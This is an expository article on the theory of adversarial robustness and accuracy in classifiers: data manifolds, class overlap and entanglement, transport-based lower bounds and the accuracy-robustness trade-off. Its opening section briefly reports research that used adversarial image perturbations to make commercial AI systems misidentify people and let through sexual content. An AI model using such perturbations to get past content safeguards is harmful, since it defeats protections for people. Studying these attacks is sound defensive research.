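# Adversarial robustness and accuracy when classes interleave on a data manifold

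## Data manifolds, interleaved classes and robustness: the background

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, mislabels it. In images the change is often too small for a person to see. In a survey of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) traces the phenomenon to work from 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups independently showed how to compute such inputs for neural networks by following a gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input has the most effect. A decade of proposed defences has not removed the problem. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used publicly available image models to compute small changes to images, then used them against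 commercial systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Their attempts to make the systems misidentify people or let through sexual content succeeded at rates from 22% to 100% across six models.

Developers can make a network harder to fool through adversarial training, in which they search for the most damaging small perturbation of each training example and train on the perturbed version. NIST notes that this usually reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs. One proposed explanation is the shape of the data. If inputs of different classes wind around each other, a boundary that follows every bend will predict well, but a small perturbation may move an input across it.

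### The data manifold

An image is a point in a space with one axis for each pixel value. CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, dogs and trucks, has images of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each. The dimension of its space, 3,072, is called the ambient dimension. Nearly every point in that space looks like static, so researchers commonly assume that natural images lie on or near a manifold, a surface that may curve but looks from close up like flat space of some lower dimension. This lower dimension is called the intrinsic dimension. *The Effect of Manifold Entanglement and Intrinsic Dimensionality on Learning* (Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones, 2022) describes it for images as the number of ways a picture can vary without changing its meaning, for instance by a shift in lighting. The codimension is the ambient dimension minus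 the intrinsic dimension.

For images the codimension is very large. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) estimate the intrinsic dimension of the natural images in a CIFAR-10 class at about 20, which leaves some 3,050 directions that lead off the manifold. Their method uses the distances between each image and its two nearest neighbours, and it underestimates the dimension unless the sample is enormous, but even a value several times higher would leave a codimension close to 3,000. An adversary can use these off-manifold directions. *On-manifold* adversarial examples, a term from *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018), stay on the data manifold, and off-manifold ones leave it.

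### Two kinds of accuracy

A norm is a rule for measuring the size of a change. Given a norm, the perturbation ball B(x, ε) around an input x contains every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, and the perturbation radius ε is the largest change the adversary may make. Two common norms are the Euclidean norm, which is straight-line distance, and the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any single value. On CIFAR-10, most researchers use the maximum norm with ε = 8/255, or about 0.031 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. The adversary may then change all 3,072 values at once, each by up to 8 of 255 brightness steps. Changing every value by the full amount moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 1.7, so a radius is hard to interpret unless the norm is stated.

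Let (x, y) be a random input with its label, and let g be a classifier. Then

standard accuracy of g = Pr( g(x) = y )

robust accuracy of g at radius ε = Pr( g(x′) = y for every x′ in B(x, ε) )

Robust accuracy can never exceed standard accuracy, because x lies in its own ball. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call robust accuracy "astuteness". They call a classifier "robust" if it gives one answer throughout the ball, right or wrong, so a program that answers "cat" to everything is perfectly robust. The two accuracies can differ greatly. One ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Salvatore and colleagues examined has a standard accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0%. Nobody can test every point in a ball of 3,072 dimensions, so testers run a set of strong attacks and count the inputs on which all of them fail. A measured robust accuracy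 is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a better attack may lower it.

The formula requires the classifier to predict the original label y everywhere in the ball. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, distinguish three definitions, which compare the prediction at x′ with the prediction at x, with the true label of x, or with the true label of x′. All three agree if the classifier is right at x and the true label stays the same across the ball. Benchmarks use the true label of x for practical reasons, because, as *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) explains, a tester then needs only the label that comes with the data.

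Adversarial training aims at robust accuracy directly. In the formulation that Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, take from earlier work by Madry and colleagues, it looks for the classifier g that minimises

E( max over x′ in B(x, ε) of loss(g(x′), y) ),

the average, over the data, of the worst loss within each ball. Ordinary training minimises the average loss at x alone.

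Some problems have a ceiling on standard accuracy as well. Suppose that, of all inputs with exactly the value x, 70% carry label 1 and 30% carry label 0. The best possible guess is 1, and it is wrong 30% of the time. The Bayes classifier makes the best guess at every input, and the error that remains is the Bayes error. With two classes, and with η(x) for the probability of label 1 at x,

Bayes error = E( min(η(x), 1 − η(x)) ).

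The Bayes classifier has the highest possible standard accuracy. It is defined separately at each input, without regard to neighbouring inputs, so it is not guaranteed to have the highest robust accuracy.

Most classifiers output probabilities along with a label. The confidence is the probability of the predicted label, and the log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two classes. At the input above, the correct confidence is 0.7 and the log-odds are ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. With two classes, a confidence of 0.99 corresponds to log-odds of about 4.6. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest rate at which its output changes per unit of change in its input, so it limits how abruptly the confidence or log-odds can change. A local Lipschitz constant covers only the surroundings of given points.

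### Overlap, closeness and entanglement

Classes can interleave in several ways, and the consequences for a classifier differ.

Overlap means that the same input occurs with more than one label. *Geometrical Complexity of Classification Problems* (Ho, 2003) gives the example of the lower-case letter "l" and the numeral "1", which have the same shape in many fonts. A program given only the shape cannot always distinguish them, so the Bayes error is above zero, and neither more data nor a larger network will reduce it.

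Classes are close when points of different classes lie within a small distance of each other. Take two parallel line segments 0.01 apart, with one class on each. The Bayes error is zero and a straight line separates the classes, but a change of 0.005 can move any point to the middle of the gap. Yang and colleagues call classes r-separated if any two points of different classes are at least 2r apart, so these segments are r-separated only for r up to 0.005.

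Entanglement describes how complicated the boundary between the classes has to be. Ho illustrates it with classes laid out like the squares of a checkerboard. If each square shrinks to leave an empty strip around it, the classes neither overlap nor touch, and on a large enough board the strip can be as wide as one likes. The boundary must still go around every square. Kienitz and colleagues define entanglement as the number of connected flat pieces that a boundary needs to separate the classes perfectly. In the plane, the pieces are line segments. The parallel segments above need only one, while a staircase of five steps needs nine. *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers* (2023) gives a similar count, but for the boundary of a trained network, which may have more pieces than the data require.

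The literature often conflates these properties. *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss* (Frosst, Papernot and Hinton, 2019) uses "entanglement" for how close points of the same class are relative to points of different classes. By this measure, a class made up of several distant clusters can still have low entanglement, so a checkerboard of tight clusters with wide strips between them would score low even if its boundary needs many pieces. One measure Ho describes links all the data points into the shortest possible network and counts the points with a link to the other class. Ho points out that this count is high both for heavily interleaved classes and for classes that a straight line separates by a narrow margin.

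Part of the confusion comes from an older list of what makes classification hard, which *How Complex is your classification problem?* (2018) repeats: ambiguous classes, complex boundaries, and too few samples for the number of dimensions. Ambiguity is overlap and boundary complexity is entanglement, but the list does not include closeness separately. *Reducing Data Complexity using Autoencoders with Class-informed Loss Functions* (2021) puts "interleaved" classes under boundary complexity but proposes measuring them partly by class overlap. Even Kienitz and colleagues, whose definition avoids this confusion, pick similar-looking classes such as cats and dogs for their measurements because classes that lie closer might also be more entangled. That is a reasonable guess about photographs, but it does not follow from their definition.

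### Two spirals in a disc

Two interleaved spirals show how closeness and entanglement can rise together or apart. In an Archimedean spiral the distance from the centre grows in proportion to the angle, ρ = aθ, so each full turn lies 2πa outside the last. An arm that makes N turns and ends at the rim of a disc of radius R has a = R/(2πN), and its successive turns are R/N apart. Now give this arm to one class, and give the other class the same arm rotated by half a turn. The second arm runs midway between the turns of the first, and the gap between the classes is about

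gap = R/(2N).

The arms would meet at the centre, so the data leave out the first half-turn of each. The shortest Euclidean distance between the classes is then within 3% of the value given by the formula. Each arm has intrinsic dimension 1 in an ambient space of dimension 2. The classes do not overlap, so the Bayes error is zero.

With R = 1, the gap is 0.1 for five turns and 0.025 for twenty. No classifier can reach 100% robust accuracy once ε exceeds half the gap, because a point midway between the arms is then within ε of inputs from both classes, and whichever label the classifier gives it is wrong for one of those inputs. This limits ε to 0.05 with five turns and 0.0125 with twenty.

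The number of straight pieces in the boundary also grows with the number of turns, N. A straight line through the centre of the disc meets the arms 4N times, and the class alternates from one meeting to the next, so the boundary must cross that line at least 4N − 1 times. Each straight piece can cross it only once, so the boundary needs at least 19 pieces for five turns and 79 for twenty.

Adding turns inside a fixed disc thus raises both closeness and entanglement. Enlarging the disc in proportion to the number of turns N, so that R = 2N × gap, raises only entanglement, because the gap stays constant while the boundary gets longer and more complicated.

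| Turns (N) | Disc radius (R) | Gap between classes | Largest radius for full robustness | Boundary pieces needed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 19 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.025 | 0.0125 | 79 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 79 |

A flat disc with a Euclidean radius of more than 19 fits inside the space of possible CIFAR-10 images, even though pixel values run only from 0 to 1. This is possible because the space has so many dimensions.

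Experiments with spirals do not always separate the effect of entanglement from that of a narrower gap between classes. Kienitz and colleagues use the rotation angle of their spirals as a proxy for entanglement, but they also rescale every dataset to fit a unit cube, so a longer spiral has a narrower gap. Horenko added turns to a pair of spirals in *Entropic perspective on AI resilience, data-minimal learning and optimal control* (2023) and found that smaller and smaller perturbations changed the classifiers' predictions. Horenko attributes this to the decision function becoming more bent and does not report the gap. If the spirals kept their overall size, the shrinking gap would be enough to explain the result.

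### The question and four answers

Given a data distribution, a norm and a radius ε, can a single classifier come close to the standard accuracy of the Bayes classifier, be confident where the labels are clear, and still give the correct label throughout the ε-ball around nearly every input? If no such classifier exists, the next question is whether the cause is overlap, closeness or entanglement of the classes. If one does exist, the question is whether ordinary training can find it with a realistic amount of data. For real images, the answer depends on how far apart the classes are and how entangled they are, and researchers have tried to measure both.

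Researchers hold four positions on the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The first is that the data themselves force it. NIST calls the trade-off inherent, and *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk* (2022) cites results showing that it remains even with unlimited data. Yang and colleagues hold that a classifier can be both accurate and robust when classes are well separated, and that current training methods cause the loss of accuracy seen in practice. A third view, which Morris and colleagues attribute to Preetum Nakkiran, is that a classifier with both properties can exist but is too complex for simple families of models to express. The fourth is that the robustness requirement is itself misstated. Requiring a fixed label within a fixed radius assumes that the true label never changes within that radius, and Diochnos and colleagues point out that this is not true in general.

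## What nearby points with different labels make impossible

Some limits on robustness follow from the positions of the data alone, so they hold for every classifier, regardless of its size or training. Researchers in all four camps accept these limits.

### Two inputs with a perturbation in common

Let u and v be two inputs with different labels, a distance d apart in the adversary's norm. If d is at most 2ε, their midpoint lies in both perturbation balls, and any label there is wrong for one of the two inputs, so no classifier can be right throughout both balls. With images, the adversary can always use this midpoint, because the average of two images has pixel values between 0 and 1 and is therefore a valid image. If d is larger than 2ε, the balls don't overlap, and a classifier can give each ball its own label.

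This argument limits robust accuracy, but whether standard accuracy also suffers depends on whether d exceeds ε. If d lies between ε and 2ε, a classifier can be right at both u and v and throughout one of the two balls, so it loses no standard accuracy. If d is at most ε, each ball contains both inputs. A classifier that is right throughout the ball around u then gives v the label of u, which is wrong. Any classifier that is right at both inputs must therefore be wrong somewhere in each ball.

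### From pairs to whole distributions

A single pair of nearby points with different labels usually has almost no probability, so the limit on robust accuracy depends on how many such pairs the adversary can form while using each input only once. One cat picture may lie close to a hundred dog pictures, but a classifier can get the cat picture wrong and still get all hundred dog pictures right.

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, turned this into an exact formula. Optimal transport is the theory of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. Take two equally likely classes and pair off all the probability of one with all the probability of the other. A pair costs 0 if its two balls meet and 1 if they do not. Let T be the lowest possible average cost:

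T = min over pairings of Pr( B(X₁, ε) and B(X₀, ε) do not meet ),

where X₁ and X₀ are the paired inputs from the two classes. The theorem is then

minimum robust error = (1 − T)/2.

Robust error is one minus robust accuracy, and the minimum is over all classifiers. If T = 1, no inputs from different classes are close enough for the adversary to pair, and some classifier reaches 100% robust accuracy. If T = 0, every input can be paired with one from the other class, and no classifier does better than one that always gives the same answer. At ε = 0, only identical inputs can be paired, and the formula gives the Bayes error. With an adversary, nearby points of different classes therefore cause unavoidable error, as identical inputs with different labels do without one. Entanglement affects the result only so far as a winding boundary brings more points of different classes near each other.

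The first half of the proof is the two-ball argument. A share 1 − T of each class can be paired with points of the other class whose balls meet theirs. Every classifier fails on at least one member of each pair, and each class holds half the probability, so the error is at least (1 − T)/2. The second half shows that some classifier has an error no higher than this bound. For finitely many equally likely points, Bhagoji and colleagues note, this is essentially the König–Egerváry theorem about graphs. In this graph, a line joins any two points of different classes whose balls meet. The theorem states that the largest number of lines with no endpoint in common equals the smallest number of points that together touch every line. If those points are counted as errors, the classifier can label all the others correctly, because no balls of different classes meet among them.

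Four points are enough to check this by hand. Let ε = 1, and put class A at 0 and 3 on a line and class B at 1.5 and 10, each point with probability 1/4. The ball around 1.5 meets the balls around 0 and 3, and the ball around 10 meets none. Pairing 0 with 1.5 costs 0, and pairing 3 with 10 costs 1. Swapping the partners gives the same two costs, so T = 1/2 and the minimum robust error should be 1/4. It cannot be lower, because every classifier fails at 0 or at 1.5. A classifier that assigns A below 6 and B above fails only at 1.5, so its robust error is exactly 1/4, even though three of the four points have balls that meet a ball from the other class.

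That classifier also mislabels the unperturbed input 1.5, which is unnecessary. If it answers B strictly between 1 and 2 as well, its standard accuracy rises to 100% and its robust accuracy stays at 75%. Now move the points closer together, with class A at 0 and 1.6 and class B at 0.8 and 10. The same balls meet, so T does not change and the best robust accuracy is still 75%. But the point 0.8 now lies within ε of both A points, and a classifier has to choose:

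| Classifier for the closer points | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Right at all four inputs | 100% | 25% |
| Gives up the input 0.8 | 75% | 75% |

The transport formula is the same for both layouts, but only the second forces a trade-off between robust and standard accuracy, so a ceiling on robust accuracy is not by itself evidence that robustness lowers standard accuracy.

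On the two spirals, the ceiling on robust accuracy drops suddenly when ε reaches half the gap between neighbouring turns. Suppose each class is spread evenly along its arm. With N turns and the first half-turns left out, a ray from the centre crosses the data 2N − 1 times, and the class alternates from one crossing to the next. Once ε reaches half the gap, the adversary can pair the second crossing with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on. Outer turns are longer and hold more probability, so all the probability at each even-numbered crossing can be matched with probability at the next crossing out. This gives a robust error of at least (N − 1)/(2N − 1). With five turns and a gap of 0.1, the best robust accuracy is 100% just below ε = 0.05 and at most 56% from there on, although the Bayes error is zero throughout. With twenty turns and the same gap, the threshold is the same and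 the ceiling above it is 51%.

### Two Gaussian classes

The transport cost rarely has a simple formula, but it does for Gaussian classes. Suppose inputs with label +1 have mean μ and inputs with label −1 have mean −μ, and both classes have covariance Σ. Bhagoji and colleagues show that the adversary's best attack shifts each whole class towards the other by a fixed vector z with ‖z‖ ≤ ε. It chooses z to minimise

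s = √( (μ − z)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ − z) ),

which is half the distance that remains between the means, in units of the data's spread. The minimum robust error is Q(s), the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds s. A linear classifier, whose boundary is flat, achieves exactly this error, so no neural network can improve on it.

If the features are independent with standard deviation 1, the adversary is Euclidean and the mean has length 2, then s = 2 − ε. The minimum error rises from 2.3% with no adversary to 15.9% at ε = 1. The same flat boundary is optimal at every radius below 2, so there is no trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Bhagoji and colleagues find this whenever the adversary's norm has the same shape as the spread of the data.

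Under the maximum norm the optimal boundary can change with ε. Each coordinate of z then equals that of μ up to a limit of ε, so the adversary can completely erase any feature whose mean is no larger than ε. Suppose one feature has mean 1.5 and another 900 features have mean 0.1 each. Together the weak features are very informative, but at ε = 0.1 the adversary can cancel all of them. The formulas give these accuracies:

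| Linear classifier | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights all 901 features in the best way for unperturbed inputs | 99.96% | 73.4% |
| Uses only the strong feature | 93.3% | 91.9% |

No classifier exceeds 91.9% robust accuracy here. Standard accuracy falls because the adversary's norm does not match the spread of the data. Entanglement does not contribute to this loss, because the optimal boundary is flat in either case.

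### Cruder bounds, and bounds from samples

*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) derives limits that require less knowledge of the data. Pair the inputs of one class with those of the other so that the average distance between paired inputs is as small as possible, and call that average W. At most a share W/ε of the pairs can be more than ε apart, so the minimum robust error is at least (1 − W/ε)/2. If W is half of ε, every classifier has a robust error of at least 25%. A related bound covers classes that each cluster around a centre. If the centres are a distance D apart, and at most a share τ(t) of either class lies farther than t from its own centre, the minimum robust error is at least 1/2 − τ((ε − D)/2) for any ε of at least D. These bounds are valid but not the tightest possible, because Dohmatob pairs inputs within ε of each other, while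 Bhagoji and colleagues allow 2ε.

Dohmatob contrasts the transport bounds with older work showing that if a classifier makes some mistakes in high dimensions, most inputs lie close to a misclassified one. The bounds apply even to a classifier that makes no mistakes on unperturbed inputs.

All these limits concern the true distribution, which is unknown for photographs. Researchers can instead compute the transport cost between the images of a dataset, but the resulting minimum error may be far too low. In the example with 901 features, the balls around two inputs meet at ε = 0.1 only if no feature differs by more than 0.2, and two random inputs of different classes typically differ by more than 4 in at least one feature. No sample of realistic size would contain a pair that close, so the computed minimum error would be zero, while the true one is 8.1%. Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021),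 in *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, saw the same effect in simulated Gaussian data with 100 features, and found that the gap between the sample bound and the true one grows with the dimension. A large bound computed from a sample shows that those points cannot be classified robustly, but a bound of zero is much weaker evidence about new inputs.

The limit can also jump when a point barely moves. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, place three equally likely classes at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), measure distance as the sum of the absolute coordinate differences, and set ε = 1. The balls of radius ε around the three points all contain the origin, so the adversary can move every input there, and the minimum robust error is 2/3. If the third point moves outwards even slightly, its ball no longer meets the others,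 and the minimum falls to 1/3.

For this reason Kim and Kwon study smoother adversaries, which face a penalty that grows gradually with the length of the move instead of a hard limit at ε. For data in a bounded region, they prove that a classifier fitted to n samples comes within a margin of the best possible robust loss, and that this margin shrinks at the rate n^(−1/k). Here k can be any number greater than both 2 and a measure of the data's intrinsic dimension. Halving the margin takes 2ᵏ times as many samples. For k = 21, just above the intrinsic dimension that Salvatore and colleagues estimated for a CIFAR-10 class, that is about two million times as many. If k had to exceed the ambient dimension of 3,072, it would be impossible to collect enough samples.

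### How steep a confident classifier has to be

A classifier may also need to be confident, and confidence on both sides of a narrow gap requires a steep function. Let f(x) be the log-odds in favour of label 1, and let K be the Lipschitz constant of f in the adversary's norm. Suppose u has label 1, v has label 0, and the classifier should give each correct label a confidence of at least c. Then f(u) must be at least ln(c/(1 − c)), and f(v) must be at most minus that amount. Over a distance d, the function can change by at most K·d, so

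K·d ≥ 2 ln(c/(1 − c)).

If two images with different labels are 0.212 apart in the maximum norm, or 54 of 255 brightness steps, a classifier with a confidence of 0.99 in both labels must have log-odds of 4.6 at one image and −4.6 at the other. The Lipschitz constant K of the log-odds must therefore be at least 9.19/0.212, or about 43. For a confidence of 0.999, K must be at least about 65.

A classifier can be steep between classes and still be robust at the usual radius. With a slope of 43, moving u by 0.031 lowers the log-odds by at most 1.4, from 4.6 to about 3.2, which leaves the confidence at about 0.96. To change the label, an adversary must move the image by at least 0.106, half the distance to v. In general, the label cannot change if K·ε is smaller than the log-odds at the input. For an input with confidence 0.99 and ε = 8/255, this allows a slope of up to about 146.

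The requirement is stricter if the classifier must stay confident throughout both balls, because the change must then happen in the gap between them, which has width d − 2ε rather than d. For a confidence of 0.99, K must be a little over 61 at ε = 0.031 and over 760 at ε = 0.1, and it grows without limit as 2ε approaches d. A classifier can label both balls correctly up to the point where they touch, but near that point it needs an extremely steep function to do so confidently.

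These calculations involve only the slope near the data and between the classes, while the global Lipschitz constant also depends on the slope in places that no perturbed input can reach. Liang and Huang (2020), in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, prove that if the classes are more than 2ε apart, some neural network has a robust accuracy of 100%, and that such a network can have an arbitrarily large global Lipschitz constant. Yang and colleagues had already built a robust classifier from distances to the classes, but their construction requires knowing the data distribution. Liang and Huang's theorem does not say how large the network must be, or whether training would find it.

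The distinction matters because many defences try to keep the global constant small, usually by shrinking the norms of a network's layers. With a global cap of K = 1, the classifier could be at most 53% confident in the two images above. Liang and Huang tried several ways of shrinking layer norms on CIFAR-10. Every network they trained this way had practically zero robust accuracy at ε = 4/255 and 8/255. At 1/255 the results were mixed. One standard network had a robust accuracy of 37.0% with no penalty on its norms, 28.2% with the strongest setting of the most common penalty, and 43.2% with a mild setting of another. Adversarially trained networks were much more robust, even though their layer norms were at least as large as those of ordinary networks.

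### Confidence where the balls meet

Once two balls meet, steepness no longer helps. At a shared point the probabilities of the two labels add up to 1. Let q be the lowest probability that the classifier gives to an input's correct label anywhere in its ball. Then for the two inputs

q(u) + q(v) ≤ 1.

Bhagoji and colleagues prove in the paper on cross-entropy that, for two classes, the only restrictions are these inequalities, one for each pair of intersecting balls, and the requirement that each q lie between 0 and 1. Any set of values that satisfies these restrictions can be attained by some classifier.

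Most networks learn by minimising cross-entropy loss, which is −ln of the probability given to the correct label. If u and v are equally likely and their balls meet, the average of the two worst-case losses is lowest when q(u) = q(v) = 1/2, where it equals ln 2, or about 0.693. If q(u) is 0.99, q(v) can be at most 0.01, and the average loss is at least about 2.3. If u is twice as likely as v, the best values are q(u) = 2/3 and q(v) = 1/3. A classifier should give the same probabilities when a single input occurs with both labels in those proportions, so here too the adversary makes close inputs behave like overlapping ones. If u and v are more than ε apart, the classifier can hedge only in the region the balls share and still be confident at u and v themselves.

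For a finite dataset, finding the lowest robust cross-entropy is a convex optimisation problem, which a computer can solve exactly. In the first four-point example, the solution gives the correct label a worst-case probability of 2/3 at each A point, 1/3 at the B point at 1.5, and 1 at the isolated point, for an average loss of 0.48. The predicted labels are the same as those of the classifier that minimises robust error. That classifier could give the correct label at 1.5 a probability of zero, but under cross-entropy this would make the loss infinite. With two equally likely classes, the minimum never exceeds ln 2, because a classifier can assign each class a probability of one half everywhere.

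In the Gaussian case, robustness can reduce confidence even where it doesn't reduce accuracy. Bhagoji and colleagues prove that the best log-odds are again linear in the input, with slope 2Σ⁻¹(μ − z). In the Euclidean example with a mean of length 2, the log-odds at the centre of a class fall from 8 without an adversary to 4 at ε = 1, so the confidence there falls from 0.9997 to 0.98. The predicted label of every input stays the same.

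With more than two classes, several balls may share a point. García Trillos and García Trillos (2025) show in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* that whenever the balls around inputs from different classes share a point, the worst-case probabilities for those inputs must add up to at most 1. In Kim and Kwon's three-point example, the lowest cross-entropy is ln 3, or 1.10, when all three balls share a point. It drops to 0.46 when the third point moves away.

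With three classes, unlike two, choosing labels at random can lower the robust error. If one point of each class lies at each corner of an equilateral triangle with sides of 1.9ε, every two of the Euclidean ε-balls around these points overlap, but no point belongs to all three. A classifier that gives each input a fixed label can be right throughout only one ball, so its robust error is at least 2/3. A classifier that chooses between the two labels with equal probability wherever two balls overlap has an error of only 1/2, provided the adversary cannot predict the draw. This pattern of overlap cannot occur under the maximum norm, because the balls are boxes with parallel sides, and such boxes always have a common point if every two of them meet.

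The same restrictions on q apply whatever the loss. García Trillos and García Trillos use a family of losses with a parameter α,

loss(q) = (1 − q^(1−α)) / (1 − α).

At α = 0 this is 1 − q, the probability of a wrong answer, and as α approaches 1 it becomes cross-entropy. Between these values the lowest possible loss rises with α, so a lower bound on robust error is also a lower bound on cross-entropy, though a loose one. For α below 1 the best classifier may give some labels a probability of exactly zero, as it may under robust error. Checking every group of classes takes a lot of computation when there are many classes, but leaving out the larger groups still gives a valid lower bound. In a test on images of four handwritten digits, allowing groups of three as well as pairs made little difference at small radii.

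A low robust cross-entropy guarantees a low robust error when some classifier can be right throughout every ball. Each mistake then has a loss of at least ln 2, so a robust cross-entropy of 0.1 means a robust error of at most about 14%. The guarantee can fail where balls of different classes meet. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) cites a result by Meunier and colleagues that no convex loss, including cross-entropy, leads to the lowest robust error on every distribution.

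In the counterexample, both classes are spread evenly over the same ball of radius ε around the origin. A classifier's log-odds for label 1 are 1/n everywhere except at the origin, where they are −1/n. As n grows, its robust cross-entropy approaches ln 2, the best possible value. Its robust error is 100% for every n, because the adversary can move any input with label 1 to the origin and any input with label 0 away from it. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a robust error of only 50%.

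These two classes overlap completely, which is unusual, but the failure can also occur without overlap. According to Frank, for data with a probability density, convex losses of this kind are reliable exactly when some optimal attack leaves almost no input equally likely to have either label. Suppose each class occupies one of two parallel strips, close enough for the adversary to move both onto the same strip halfway between them. Every optimal attack then makes both labels equally likely for every input, so the condition fails. Even perfectly minimising cross-entropy therefore does not guarantee the lowest robust error, although a straight line separates the strips.

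## The case that the data force a trade-off

In the four-point example with the points closer together, a classifier had to misclassify one input to be robust on the others. Showing that the data force a trade-off requires a stronger example, in which the choice between accuracy and robustness affects most inputs and neither more data nor better training helps. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs such a distribution.

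### One reliable feature and many weak ones

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals y with probability p, which is at least one half, and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features is normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small and positive. With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of any one of these d features matches the label only 51% of the time. The sign of their average matches it 99.87% of the time, because averaging shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to 0.01.

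At ε = 2η in the maximum norm, here 0.06, the adversary can subtract 2ηy from each weak feature. Their mean moves from ηy to −ηy, so they look exactly as they would for the opposite label. Tsipras and colleagues prove that for every ε of at least 2η,

if standard accuracy ≥ 1 − δ, then robust accuracy ≤ δ · p/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 99.9% standard accuracy has at most 1.9%.

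The proof compares two groups of inputs. Let e₁ be the classifier's error rate on unperturbed inputs whose first feature is right, and e₂ its error rate on those whose first feature is wrong. A standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ means that

p·e₁ + (1 − p)·e₂ ≤ δ.

Now let the adversary reverse the weak features and leave the first one alone. An input whose first feature was right becomes indistinguishable from an unperturbed input of the opposite class whose first feature is wrong. The classifier mislabels a share e₂ of such unperturbed inputs, and each of those mistakes is the correct answer for the attacked input. By the same reasoning, it is correct on a share e₁ of the attacked inputs whose first feature was wrong. Hence

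robust accuracy ≤ p·e₂ + (1 − p)·e₁.

Multiplying the first inequality by p/(1 − p) gives

p·e₂ + (p²/(1 − p))·e₁ ≤ δ · p/(1 − p).

Since p is at least one half, p²/(1 − p) is at least 1 − p. The left side is therefore at least as large as the bound on robust accuracy, which proves the theorem.

The first feature is wrong for 5% of inputs, so a classifier with 99% accuracy must get at least four fifths of those inputs right. To do that, it has to rely on the weak features over the first one. But an adversary can make the other 95% of inputs look like these, and the classifier then gets at most a fifth of them right, or 19% of all inputs. For each rare input it gets right by following the weak features, it gets 19 common ones wrong under attack.

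The following accuracies can be calculated directly for three classifiers:

| Classifier | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = η | Robust accuracy at ε = 2η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages the weak features | 99.87% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Bayes classifier, which combines all features | 99.95% | 67% | 0.6% |
| Uses only the first feature | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The last row reaches the theorem's cap, because δ = 1 − p gives a limit of p. All three classifiers have flat boundaries, so entanglement does not cause the conflict. If the first feature always matched the label, a classifier could use it alone and score perfectly on both measures for any ε below 1. The conflict arises because the only feature still useful under attack leaves the classes overlapping, and the attack corrupts the features that would separate them.

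Ordinary training leads to the fragile solution. Tsipras and colleagues prove this for a linear support vector machine, a classifier trained to separate classes with a flat boundary and a wide margin, when η is at least 4/√d and p is at most 0.975. Minimising the ordinary loss over the whole distribution gives a standard accuracy above 99% and a robust accuracy below 1%, while minimising the adversarial loss makes both accuracies equal to p. Both results assume full knowledge of the distribution, so more data would not change them.

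### From the model to images

Tsipras and colleagues argue that real images also contain many weak features of this kind. They trained linear classifiers to tell 5s from 7s in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on only the most strongly correlated pixels was more robust than the adversarially trained one. Adding more weakly correlated pixels raised standard accuracy and lowered robustness, as in the model.

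Tsipras and colleagues' experiments with neural networks are also consistent with the theorem. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training at ε = 8/255 raised robust accuracy from 0% to 41.93% but lowered standard accuracy from 92.20% to 79.57%. A shortage of training images does not obviously explain this drop. When they used very few images, adversarial training sometimes improved standard accuracy, most clearly on MNIST, and the drop appeared as they added more. If too little data were the whole cause, the drop should have shrunk with more images.

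People classify images accurately and are hard to fool with small perturbations, which might seem to count against a trade-off. Tsipras and colleagues answer that people are less accurate than the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore. Even if a perfect and robust classifier exists, a model that gets its accuracy from brittle features will lose some of it when training stops the model from using them.

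*Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) finds that, in the feature models it analyses, the trade-off comes entirely from non-robust features, and that the gap between standard and robust accuracy cannot exceed what those features contribute to standard accuracy. By this account, the trade-off should be large wherever non-robust features are very useful, and *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that medical images contain many useful non-robust features.

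### The reply that the classes are not separated

Yang and colleagues object that the distribution is not r-separated for any positive r. Inputs with different labels can come arbitrarily close because the first feature is sometimes wrong and normal distributions are unbounded. They add that the theorem applies only if ε is at least the distance between the class means in each weak feature, while typical perturbations are much smaller than the gaps they measured between classes of real images. Because separated classes always permit an accurate and robust classifier, they conclude that the trade-off in image classification is not intrinsic.

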